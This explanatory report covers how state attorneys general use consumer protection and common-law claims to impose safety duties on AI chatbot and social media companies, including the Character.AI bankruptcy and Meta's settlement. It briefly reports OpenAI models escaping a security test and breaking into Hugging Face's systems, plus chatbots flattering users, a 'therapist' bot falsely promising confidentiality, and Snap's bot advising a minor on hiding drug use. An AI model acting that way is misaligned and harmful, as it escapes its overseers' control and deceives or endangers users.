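# How state attorneys general and consumer protection law may shape chatbot safety obligations

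## What state attorneys general can do and what counts as a safety duty

An attorney general is the chief legal officer of an American state and can sue companies on behalf of the state and its residents. Attorneys general have used that power against tobacco companies, carmakers and lenders, and are now using it against the makers of AI chatbots, programs such as ChatGPT that converse in ordinary language. Florida sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in June 2026, and eight more states did so on a single day that October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). California followed in November (KSBY, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). People who say that a chatbot harmed them or a relative have filed dozens of separate suits.

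The claims in these filings are allegations until proven. The plaintiffs are asking courts to decide how safe a chatbot has to be, mostly under laws that legislators and judges made decades before chatbots existed.

### Where the power to sue comes from

The main source of a state attorney general's authority over chatbots is the state's consumer protection statute. Congress prohibited unfair or deceptive acts in trade in 1938, through the Federal Trade Commission Act, but few states had an agency to pursue consumer fraud. A cheated buyer had to sue for common-law fraud, which required proof of the seller's state of mind. *Consumer Protection in the States* (Carter, 2018), from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, describes how the states passed their own laws in the 1970s and 1980s, often on the federal model. Lawyers call them UDAP laws, for unfair and deceptive acts and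 practices. Most of them prohibit deception in general terms instead of listing forbidden tricks, which is why a law from the 1970s can apply to a chatbot.

A deceptive practice is a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. An unfair practice, under the common test, causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Deception claims depend on what a company says or leaves out, so unfairness claims, which can depend on how the product itself behaves, come closer to safety. Not every state allows both claims. In 2018 Carter counted six states with no general prohibition of unfair practices (Colorado, Delaware, Minnesota, Nevada, South Dakota and Virginia), and two more, Michigan and Rhode Island, whose courts had read the statute so narrowly that it covered almost no consumer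 transactions.

Attorneys general also have powers at common law, the body of rules that judges have built up case by case. The office descends from the English Crown's lawyer, and American courts have mostly let it keep that lawyer's authority. *Common Law Powers* (Myers 2018), a chapter of the attorneys general's own handbook, treats *Florida ex rel. Shevin v. Exxon* (1976) as the leading case. Florida's attorney general had sued several oil companies on behalf of public bodies without asking those bodies first. A federal appeals court rejected the companies' objection, holding that unless the legislature has taken a power away, an attorney general "typically may exercise all such authority as the public interest requires." Most states follow this rule, with exceptions. Arizona's supreme court held in 1960 that its attorney general could not sue merely to further the interests of the general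 public, and Idaho's legislature can change any common-law power the office has. Negligence and public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, began as common-law claims, so Arizona's attorney general has more need of a statute to bring them than Florida's does.

A third basis for suing is *parens patriae*, under which the state sues as guardian of its people. In *Alfred L. Snapp & Son v. Puerto Rico* (1982), the US Supreme Court held that the state must have a "quasi-sovereign" interest, meaning its own stake in something like the health of its population, apart from the interests of particular residents. *Parens Patriae Standing of Attorneys General* explains that the doctrine began in the common law and that legislatures have since written it into state and federal statutes.

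In practice, a state pleads whatever claims are available to it. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) relies on both the state's UDAP law and the common law. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* lists the complaint's ten counts: four for deceptive and unfair practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

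### How a state's suit differs from a private one

A user can usually sue under the same consumer protection statute, but has more to prove. Some states require reliance, meaning the user must have believed the company's claim and acted on it. Some accept only a loss of money or property as an injury, which is hard to show for anyone who used the free version of a chatbot. Others require advance notice to the company, or proof that the practice affects the public at large. An attorney general usually faces none of these requirements. In a state that requires reliance, a parent might have to show that she read a company's safety page and let her child use the chatbot because of it, while the state would only have to show that the page was likely to mislead. Most states also do not require the attorney general to prove intent, though in 2018 Carter found that Colorado, Nevada and Wyoming required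 it in all or many cases.

A private plaintiff recovers for a loss, while a state can seek civil penalties for each violation. A court may count each consumer or each day as a separate violation. If a product has millions of users in a single state, as Florida alleges of ChatGPT, how violations are counted can matter more than the size of the penalty for each one.

An arbitration clause in a chatbot company's terms of service may keep a user from suing in court without stopping the user's state from doing so. Many consumer contracts contain these clauses, which send disputes to a private arbitrator. Virginia sued an internet lender, Net Credit, for charging up to 155% interest where state law allowed 12%, and asked for refunds for tens of thousands of borrowers. Net Credit pointed to the arbitration clauses in its loan agreements, but Virginia's supreme court unanimously rejected the argument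 in February 2021 because the state had never signed those agreements. This account comes from one side's filing, the Virginia Attorney General's *Brief in Opposition* (2021), but the ruling is well supported by precedent. In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. Waffle House* (2002), the US Supreme Court let a federal agency sue an employer in court even though the employee had agreed to arbitrate.

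One weakness of the state's suit is that the people who were hurt do not control it. The attorney general can seek refunds for consumers but is not their lawyer, as the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG) notes in *Consumer Protection 101*. The office's priorities can also change when a new attorney general takes over. Carter complains that many state agencies care more about stopping future misconduct than about compensating past victims. For chatbot safety, that focus is something of an advantage, because an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, can specify how a company must change its product. A damages award gives the company a reason to change the product but leaves it to work out how.

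### What goes into a chatbot's answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that produces text piece by piece, each time choosing a likely continuation. In training, the developer feeds the model a vast body of text and adjusts its internal numbers, or parameters, to improve its predictions. Then, in tuning, people write good answers or compare rival ones, and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so tuning is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or the users' interests. When a conversation opens, the model also receives system instructions, which users normally do not see and which set its role and limits. Filters, often separate programs, check messages and replies and can block them or bring up a crisis line. Memory carries details from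 earlier chats into new ones. Florida alleges that OpenAI turned memory on by default and that it draws users further and further in. A legal duty could attach at any of these points, but some are easier to change than others. A company can quickly rewrite system instructions or switch off memory for minors. Removing something the model absorbed in training is slow, and nobody can be sure it has worked.

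A chatbot often involves more than one company. The model provider trains the model and offers it to the public, and another business may rent access to it to build a tutoring app or an artificial companion. The provider controls the training and most of the tuning, while the app's owner typically writes the app's system instructions and decides who may use it and what it remembers. A court order generally binds only the parties to the case and those acting with them, so an order against the app's owner may leave the underlying model and every other app built on it unchanged.

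### The stages of a case

Before filing a lawsuit, most attorneys general can issue a civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena that can compel a company to produce documents, answer written questions or give sworn statements, according to *Consumer Protection* (Stempson, 2018), another chapter of the handbook. Offices often investigate together, with a few lead states handling most of the work. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that one such coalition requested information from OpenAI in June 2026. An investigation can end with the company signing an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a settlement that doesn't require the state to file a complaint.

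Otherwise the state files a complaint, which sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims. The first dispute is often over whether the case belongs in state or federal court. The company may try to move it to federal court (removal), and the state may ask the federal judge to send it back (remand). Florida prepared for a removal attempt by disclaiming any federal claim in its complaint.

Next, the company usually files a motion to dismiss, which California's state courts call a demurrer. The judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Most of the major defences first come up here: preemption, in which federal law displaces state law; Section 230, the 1996 federal law that bars treating online services as the publisher of information provided by someone else; and the First Amendment's protection of speech. If the motion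 fails, the state can continue the case and, most importantly, gather evidence, including internal messages and test results that its investigation may have missed, but it still has to prove that the company did something wrong.

Trial or settlement follows, sometimes both. Meta agreed in August 2026 to stronger child-safety measures in an $18 billion settlement that ended a trial early, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The last stage is a court order, which may be either an injunction after a verdict or a consent judgment. A consent judgment is a settlement that the court enters as its own order, so a company that breaks it risks punishment for contempt. In a nuisance case, the court may order abatement, which requires the defendant to end the nuisance or pay to end it.

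### When a legal theory creates a safety duty

A safety duty is a legal obligation to design, test, monitor, restrict or warn about a chatbot that a court can enforce. A legal theory creates one only if it gets through four steps:

1. It reaches the conduct. The statute or common-law rule has to cover what this company did, in this state.
2. It survives the defences.
3. The plaintiff can prove it, which for some claims includes proving that the chatbot caused the harm.
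4. It ends in an order that says what must change.

The fourth step is easy to overlook because companies under legal pressure often change their products anyway. Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters, voluntarily restricted what minors could do on it. After its owner went bankrupt, a coalition of 40 attorneys general raised concerns in the bankruptcy case in October 2026 that the restrictions were not compulsory and that a buyer could undo them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The restrictions may well have protected children, but no court could have made the next owner keep them.

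A court order can also contain little detail. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists five things that Florida wants from the court. The state wants OpenAI ordered to comply with the UDAP law, stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, and stop collecting minors' data without notice, parental consent and other protections. It also wants the court to find that OpenAI created a public nuisance and breached its duty of care. None of these specifies a change in how ChatGPT responds to users. A state can ask for more detail later in a case, and usually has to, because a company can't tell what to do from an order that merely repeats the statute.

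What an order requires also depends on the kind of duty it enforces. The narrowest duty is to tell the truth. A company that has called its chatbot safe for teenagers can comply by making it safe for them or, more cheaply, by deleting the claim. A duty to warn goes further, because the company must tell users or parents about a risk even if it never claimed there was none, but it still doesn't have to change the chatbot.

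A duty to design safely applies to the product itself and could require testing before release, different tuning, stronger filters or an age limit. Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity by the Numbers* reports that in December 2025, 42 attorneys general demanded that 13 technology companies test their chatbots for safety and issue warnings. That demand combines the duty to design safely with the duty to warn, though a demand from an attorney general is not an order. A duty to monitor begins once the product is in use. The company must watch for signs of harm and act on them, since a model that passed its tests can still go wrong over a conversation of several weeks. Monitoring raises a privacy problem that the other duties mostly avoid, because someone or something has to examine users' private conversations.

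One settlement can combine several of these. In 2013, Toyota settled with 30 attorneys general who had asserted that it failed to warn consumers about cars that accelerated unexpectedly. According to Stempson, Toyota had to stop misrepresenting the safety of its vehicles, stop reselling vehicles with safety defects, and make changes to monitor the safety of its certified used cars. These terms came out of consumer protection law and go well beyond truthful advertising. But Toyota agreed to them, so no court imposed them after a trial, and the terms Stempson lists do not include redesigning the cars.

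## Investigations, warning letters and claims in bankruptcy

Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot when it sued the owner of Character.AI in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Anything attorneys general obtained from chatbot companies before then came from investigations, letters and negotiation. They still use these methods alongside lawsuits because investigating and negotiating are quicker and cheaper than suing, but few of the results are legally binding.

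### What an investigation can compel

A civil investigative demand lets an attorney general obtain records that outsiders would otherwise never see. At a chatbot company, these might include pre-release safety tests, conversations flagged by filters, complaints from parents, and messages in which staff argued about whether to launch. The demand cannot force the company to change its product. If the company refuses to comply, the attorney general generally has to ask a court to enforce the demand. The company can ask the court to narrow it or throw it out, for instance because it is too broad or covers confidential legal advice. Usually the two sides negotiate over which files the company will search.

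A recent Supreme Court decision may give companies another way to resist subpoenas. In *First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport*, New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed a nonprofit for information about its donors. According to *AG Chronicles* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Kelley Drye, the court held unanimously that the subpoena had injured the nonprofit's First Amendment right of association, even though the state had not yet enforced it. An organisation with such an injury can object in federal court without waiting for enforcement. A chatbot company has no donors to protect, so it would have to point to some constitutional right of its own. It might have an argument for withholding internal debates about what its model should say, but safety test results look much harder to withhold on this ground.

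The documents matter later because many claims depend on what the company knew. Negligence concerns risks that the company should have foreseen, and some states require proof of intent even under their consumer protection statutes. A company's own files are the best evidence of both. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Kentucky used Character.AI's records in its complaint to count more than 21.6 million US accounts. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) gives a figure of more than 2.1 million accounts registered to minors, so the company would struggle to argue that it did not know children were using its app.

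### Texas: a settlement and two inquiries

In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software uses generative AI to summarise hospital patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. A hallucination is a confident but false statement by a model. Texas alleged that the company's accuracy claims were deceptive. It released its claims in return for an assurance of voluntary compliance, which the two sides asked a state district court to approve in late August, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2024).

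The assurance runs for five years. Healthcare IT News' *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* reports that Pieces must disclose what its error figures mean and how it calculates them, or hire an independent auditor. Pieces paid no civil penalty, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that the statute allows up to $10,000 per violation. Pieces denied wrongdoing and complained that the state had misdescribed the deal. The company said in a statement, quoted by Alder in *The HIPAA Journal*, that the assurance "makes no mention of the safety of Pieces products."

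The company seems to be right on that point. Pieces can comply fully without making its software any more accurate, though hospitals that can see how Pieces calculates an error rate are better placed to demand a lower one. The promise is enforceable. Under the Texas statute, breaking an assurance is prima facie evidence of a violation, which would give the state a large advantage in any second case.

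Texas then turned to chatbots for the general public. In December 2024 it opened investigations into Character.AI and 14 other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord, over minors' privacy and safety. The Texas Attorney General relied on two state laws. One bars digital services from sharing or selling a minor's personal information without a parent's permission and requires them to give parents control over privacy settings. The other requires companies to give notice and get consent before collecting that information. The office asserted that both laws cover minors' conversations with AI products.

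In a second inquiry, in August 2025, Texas investigated whether the companies behind Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, which lets people build their own chatbots, were misleadingly marketing chatbots as mental health tools, according to PPC Land's *Texas launches investigations into Character.AI and Meta for children's privacy*. Some of the bots had titles such as "psychologist". JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks* (2025) reports that the state issued civil investigative demands for documents that would show whether the companies had made fraudulent claims or misrepresented their privacy practices.

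That October, Character.AI announced that it would stop open-ended chats for users under 18. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, put the decision in the context of private suits as well as regulatory pressure, so it cannot be attributed to Texas alone. The Kentucky Attorney General alleges that the ban was incomplete.

### The multistate letters

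On August 25, 2025, the attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions wrote to AI companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic about the safety of children. Internal documents had just revealed that Meta approved of AI assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children". The letter, which NAAG (2025) published, lists no changes and sets no deadline. Its main instruction was "Don't hurt kids", and it ended with the warning "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." NAAG notes that the letter proposed no specific enforcement action.

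The word "knowingly" matters here. After such a letter, a company can hardly say that nobody had told it of the danger.

In a letter dated December 9 of that year, 42 attorneys general made a far more specific demand for testing and warnings. They objected to sycophantic and "delusional" outputs, and listed deaths, hospital admissions and episodes of violence in which chatbots had reportedly played a part. They said the companies might be breaching duties to warn users and not to market defective products, as well as UDAP and children's privacy laws. In some states, they added, it might be an offence for a chatbot to encourage crime or give mental health advice without a licence. The copy that the Iowa Attorney General (2025) published has 16 numbered demands, which fall roughly into the following groups.

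| Kind of duty | What the attorneys general asked companies to do |
|---|---|
| Warn | Keep a warning about harmful outputs permanently on the screen where users type; tell users if they may have been exposed to such outputs |
| Test and design | Test for sycophantic and delusional outputs before release; recall products if they cannot stop dangerous ones; block outputs to child accounts that encourage grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents; adapt conversations to the user's age |
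| Monitor | Log incidents and fixes publicly, with response times such as 24 hours for high-risk outputs; track complaints; publish a protocol for when to alert parents, police or mental health professionals |
| Organise the company | Keep decisions about revenue apart from decisions about model safety; make named executives responsible; protect staff who raise concerns |
| Allow outside scrutiny | Accept independent audits that regulators can review; let researchers test models before release and publish without the company's approval; release safety test results before launch |

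Some of these measures would make good terms for a court order, because a judge can tell whether a warning is on the screen or whether a company ran a test before launch. Others would be hard to enforce as written. The attorneys general defined a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user", including outputs in which the chatbot passes for human. That covers every factual mistake, and no company can promise that its model will make none. A company can recall a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded.

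In the letter, the attorneys general blamed sycophancy partly on tuning that gives too much weight to users' approval, such as thumbs-up ratings. They asked companies to train the people who rate answers and to publicise any changes to tuning after a problem came to light, but they did not ask them to give users' approval less weight.

The companies had until January 16, 2026 to confirm that they would make the changes, but no law required them to answer. By May 2026, some companies had begun changing their policies and practices to prepare for possible investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026).

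Attorneys general later sent letters to individual companies. In January 2026, 35 of them wrote to xAI about sexual images that its chatbot Grok had made of people without their consent. They acknowledged that other platforms had similar problems and that users shared the blame, but argued that xAI had designed some of the behaviour as "a feature, not a bug" (Singer, Chun and colleagues, 2026, *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*). Attorneys general can make nearly the same design argument in a legal complaint.

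### OpenAI's restructuring and the Hugging Face break-in

The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI had its headquarters, and Delaware, where it was incorporated, had leverage over the company beyond warning letters. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2025 it wanted to restructure so that its business could raise money more like an ordinary company. Because attorneys general supervise charities, these two could have gone to court to oppose the plan. According to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter*, they reminded OpenAI that the plan was subject to their review while urging stronger safeguards for children.

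Both offices allowed the restructuring in October 2025 on the condition that the nonprofit keep control of the new for-profit corporation and that a safety committee of the nonprofit's board keep the power to halt a model's release. In a memorandum with California, OpenAI also agreed to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers. These commitments are firmer than a press release because OpenAI made them to officials who can go to court over a charity's conduct. But they are not a court order, and they mostly settle who decides about safety, leaving the committee free to approve a release as well as halt it. The promise about teenagers is so general that a state would struggle to prove a breach, and when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on other claims, including public nuisance.

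In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within weeks, Iowa and 14 other states wrote to OpenAI. They asked it to preserve all relevant documents, take no action against whistleblowers, and stop running such tests until it could show they were under control, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

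The demand to preserve documents had the most legal force, although it sounds the most modest. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it can foresee a lawsuit, and a letter from 15 states makes one easy to foresee. The demand to stop testing was the only one that would have changed what OpenAI did with its models, and the states could not enforce it without going to court.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

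Several states began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 lawsuit alleged that its chatbots had drawn a child into an exploitative relationship and contributed to his death by suicide. The Illinois Attorney General says the investigation identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations. On October 12, 2026, the app's owner, Character Technologies, filed for bankruptcy under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

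In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell substantially all of its assets "free and clear" of other parties' claims. The buyer in such a sale generally gets the assets, and the old liabilities stay with the seller. Bankruptcy freezes most lawsuits against a company. States enforcing their regulatory laws are exempt, but a state that wins a money judgment has to collect it through the bankruptcy, along with other creditors. If the company no longer owns the chatbot, an injunction against the company would not protect anyone.

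On October 14 the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice about the sale, warning that any buyer would have to deal with "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". The notice reserved the right to object later but was not itself a formal objection or a lawsuit, as Bot Mutiny points out. The states alleged that the chatbots had posed as licensed professionals, exposed young users to sexualised and violent conduct, and encouraged children to use drugs, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026). They also cited a test by two consumer groups in which a "therapist" bot promised, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the exchange and argues that the court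 should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether it had a right to the data.

The states wanted any sale to address child safety, age checks and privacy, and set nine conditions for a buyer of the platform and its data. They said the app's limits on minors were incomplete and that a buyer could easily undo them.

The attorneys general got little at first. In late October the judge, Brendan Shannon, indicated that he would overrule objections to the bidding rules. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the company's standard contract for buyers, filed on November 5, contained none of the nine conditions. On November 14 the company chose an opening bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which was one day old and offered $10 million in cash. Under that contract the promises about users' privacy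 would end when the sale closed, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. Duncan (2026), writing for Oregon's justice department in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*, adds that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data.

In late November, 42 attorneys general formally objected, arguing that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, especially chats that users had written as minors. In the filing, they also argued that nobody could transfer the platform "without the safeguards that state consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws require" (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). They wanted the court to at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from the sale.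 Shannon still approved the opening bid, but required the company to identify the bidder's backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

Smirks and Pangs won the December auction with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. Disney won a separate licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Character.ai said in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs would not receive under-18 users' accounts or data.

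The company's promise gives the states much of what they asked for on children's data, but it covers only the accounts of people who are under 18. The states had objected to the sale of any chats that users wrote as minors. The promise would seem not to cover someone who confided in a chatbot at 16 and is now 19, or a child who registered with a false age.

The states have achieved less on safety than on privacy. The company said that the buyer was "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards" of the app, but that commitment is voluntary unless the court makes it an order. Leaving children's old accounts out of the sale does not stop the new owner from opening the chatbots to children again. Bankruptcy law also gives the states a stronger legal basis on privacy, because it restricts sales of personal information that contradict a company's privacy policy but has no matching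 rule for unsafe products.

When the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025, several states agreed not to oppose its sale in exchange for safeguards that included a permanent right for customers to delete their genetic data, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. Those terms protected data but did not require anyone to make the product safer.

The new owner of Character.AI will have to obey state consumer protection law whatever the sale order says, and a state could sue it for its own conduct. If the order included the limits on minors, the states would not need to sue to enforce them, because the court could do so directly. Shannon is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8, 2026, and the company expects to complete it around the end of the month.

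## State cases against social media companies

State attorneys general learned how to sue chatbot companies by first suing social media companies. A platform such as Instagram mostly shows people what other users have posted, and Section 230 generally keeps courts from treating the platform as the publisher of those posts. The states therefore sued over what the companies themselves had done rather than over users' posts. They challenged design features, such as notifications and endless feeds, and the companies' public statements about safety.

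### Pleading around users' posts

Nearly every attorney general in the country joined an investigation of the industry that began in 2021, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice. In October 2023 a large group of them sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, in federal court in California, while others sued in their own state courts. The federal case became part of a multidistrict litigation, in which one judge handles similar lawsuits from around the country.

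The states alleged that Meta designed its platforms in ways that drove excessive use, lied about how safe they were, and illegally collected data from children under 13, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). The data claim relied on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that states can enforce. The other claims relied mainly on state consumer protection statutes.

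The complaint's argument about notifications is an example of a design claim. It cited internal documents about a "Teen Growth" strategy that exploited teenagers' "higher tolerance for notifications", according to Axios' *How Washington and other states say Meta knowingly hurt kids* (2023). Notifications throughout the night keep a child awake whatever the messages say, so the state doesn't need to blame the people who wrote the messages. The same documents support a deception claim if they show that Meta knew of a risk while telling parents its apps were safe. Meta responded that it had already introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families.

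Design and content are sometimes hard to separate. An endless feed holds people's attention only because of the posts in it, and choosing what to show is much of what a publisher does. In October 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal litigation, held that Section 230 barred some of the states' unfairness claims but let others proceed, along with the deception claims.

Massachusetts sued Meta in state court for unfair and deceptive practices and public nuisance. On April 10, 2026, the state's highest court ruled that Section 230 did not bar the state's design claims, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026). The ruling binds only Massachusetts courts, though other state courts can adopt its reasoning. It allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether Meta had broken the law. Massachusetts courts will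 probably never decide that in this case, because the state later joined the states' settlement with Meta.

Utah's June 2025 suit against Snap, the company behind Snapchat, connects the social media cases to the chatbot cases. Utah sued under its consumer protection and privacy statutes. Much of the complaint is about familiar features such as "streaks", which reward users for messaging each other every day, but it also covers My AI, a chatbot that Snap built into the app using other companies' models. The state alleged that Snap had released My AI to children without proper testing, and that the chatbot had advised a user who claimed to be 15 on how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. Because that advice came from Snap's chatbot rather than another user, Utah could object to the words themselves and still be suing over Snap's own product.

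### What juries and a judge decided in New Mexico and Los Angeles

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, after state investigators posed as children on its apps. A jury heard the claims under the state's Unfair Practices Act, and a judge later heard the public nuisance claim. On March 24, 2026, the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed $375 million in penalties, or $5,000 per violation, but its verdict did not require Meta to change its apps. The jurors concluded that Meta hid the full extent of the harm its apps did to mental health, according to Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*.

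The changes came from the nuisance claim. On August 6 the judge ordered Meta to fund a $567 million abatement programme for young people's mental health (Lopez, 2026, *New Mexico AG claims 'victory' after judge orders Meta to pay*). Meta must also put safety measures for teenagers in place over five years (Sinkewicz, 2026, *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*). These include age verification and a limit of 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day, on accounts of users under 18. That limit is not very strict, but the order is the best evidence so far that a state can win design changes from a judge over a technology company's objections.

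New Mexico won far more in a separate case about privacy. In October a judge ruled that Meta must pay $25 billion for lies it had "systematically broadcast" about its handling of personal data, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. Meta made some of the false statements after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The award exceeds the maximum Meta will pay 47 other states under their joint settlement. Because Meta contested both New Mexico cases rather than consenting to a judgment, it can ask a higher court to overturn the results or reduce the sums.

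On March 25, the day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child. Unlike a state, she had to persuade the jury that the apps had harmed her in particular. The award is small for companies of this size, and the verdict doesn't bind other juries. But it shows that jurors can find a company careless in designing an app even when most of what the plaintiff saw there came from other users.

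### The settlement between Meta and the states

The federal trial began on August 18, 2026, with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey going first. According to *Meta To Head To Aug. Advisory Trial In States' Addiction MDL* (Atkins, 2026), Gonzalez Rogers planned to decide the claims herself with help from an eight-member advisory jury. The two sides settled on August 26, before she had decided them, and she signed their consent judgment the same day after questioning the lawyers about its details at a hearing.

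Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reported that her approval covered 29 states. The full settlement includes 47 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, American Samoa and the Northern Mariana Islands. Each state needs its own consent judgment before it can receive its guaranteed payments. Florida and New Mexico are not part of the settlement. Texas made a separate deal for more than $1 billion, which also includes a two-hour daily limit for teenagers and stricter age checks, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

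Meta denied the allegations and admitted no liability. Under its terms, the agreement sets no standard of care and no precedent in states that did not join. A family suing another company therefore cannot present the settlement as proof of what the law requires.

#### The payments

News reports put the total at $17 billion to $18 billion. The payment schedules that PPC Land added up explain most of the difference.

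| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed instalments over ten years | $11.66 billion |
| Instalments that depend on Meta's rivals | $5.02 billion |
| Settlement of separate complaints about Facebook users' data | $0.46 billion |
| States' investigation and legal costs | $0.075 billion |
| Most that the 51 jurisdictions can receive | $17.21 billion |
| Least that they can receive | $12.19 billion |

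The states announced a range of $12.1 billion to $17.1 billion, which matches the schedules if the payment for legal costs is left out. Meta (2026) and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) give a figure of about $18 billion because they include Texas. The $0.46 billion for the data complaints is unrelated to children's safety. The agreement lists crisis lines, after-school programmes and youth mental health services as possible uses for the rest, but does not require the money to be spent on them.

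The states get the $5.02 billion only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube all come under similar limits on teenagers' use. Each company can do so by signing a binding commitment, becoming subject to a law that imposes the limits, or adopting them voluntarily and having an auditor certify it. Any of the three with annual profits above $10 billion must also owe the states a comparable sum. If these conditions are not met within ten years, Meta keeps the money.

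If all three rivals adopt the limits, Meta's own limits also become stricter, whether or not the rivals pay anything. The states thus have a financial reason to pursue the other companies, and Meta has a commercial reason to want them to succeed. Another clause discourages lenient settlements with the rivals by requiring any state that gives one of them better terms to offer Meta terms at least as favourable.

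#### Limits on teenagers' use

By default, users under 18 will get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and only a parent can raise the limit. The apps will lock teenagers out from midnight to 6 a.m. and mute most notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. and during school hours. Messaging does not count towards the two hours and stays available at night. Videos of at least 22 minutes do not count either, so teenagers can still watch them after reaching the limit.

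Teenagers will also see prompts to take a break after 15 minutes of continuous use and after 60 and 90 minutes in a day. Meta must hide the number of likes by default, block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a chronological feed as an alternative to the personalised one. If the rivals adopt similar limits, the allowance will fall to one hour per app and the night lockout will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

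Most of the terms last ten years, but the daily limit and the night lockout last only five unless the rivals join in. Meta has until late February 2027 to make many of the changes, so it is too early to tell whether they help.

#### Age checks

These limits will not protect a teenager whom Meta mistakes for an adult. Within a year, Meta must assess the age of every covered user in the participating states, and the agreement sets maximum error rates. If Meta uses a commercial method, it may mistake no more than 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, and no more than 3% of those aged 13 to 15. For methods Meta builds itself, the limits are 14% and 7% in the first year, falling to 10% and 5% in the second. Accredited outside testers must check the methods annually.

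The agreement also requires Meta to treat a new user as a teenager, whatever birthday they gave, if it has not assessed their age within 14 days. Meta must build a model to look for accounts belonging to children under 13 and set yearly targets for removing those accounts.

#### The auditor

The states and Meta had until late October 2026 to choose an independent auditor, whom Meta pays. The auditor can see internal documents, raw data and systems, except legally privileged material, and will produce five annual reports. If a report identifies a serious weakness, Meta must write a plan to correct it and get the auditor's approval. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. A committee of up to six attorneys general's offices oversees the process for the states.

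The judgment prohibits Meta from making deceptive claims about its safety features for teenagers, but the auditor has no authority over this prohibition. The states can enforce it only if a majority of the committee agrees, and only after giving Meta 30 days' notice. These limits make it a surprisingly weak version of a rule that consumer protection law already imposes on every company.

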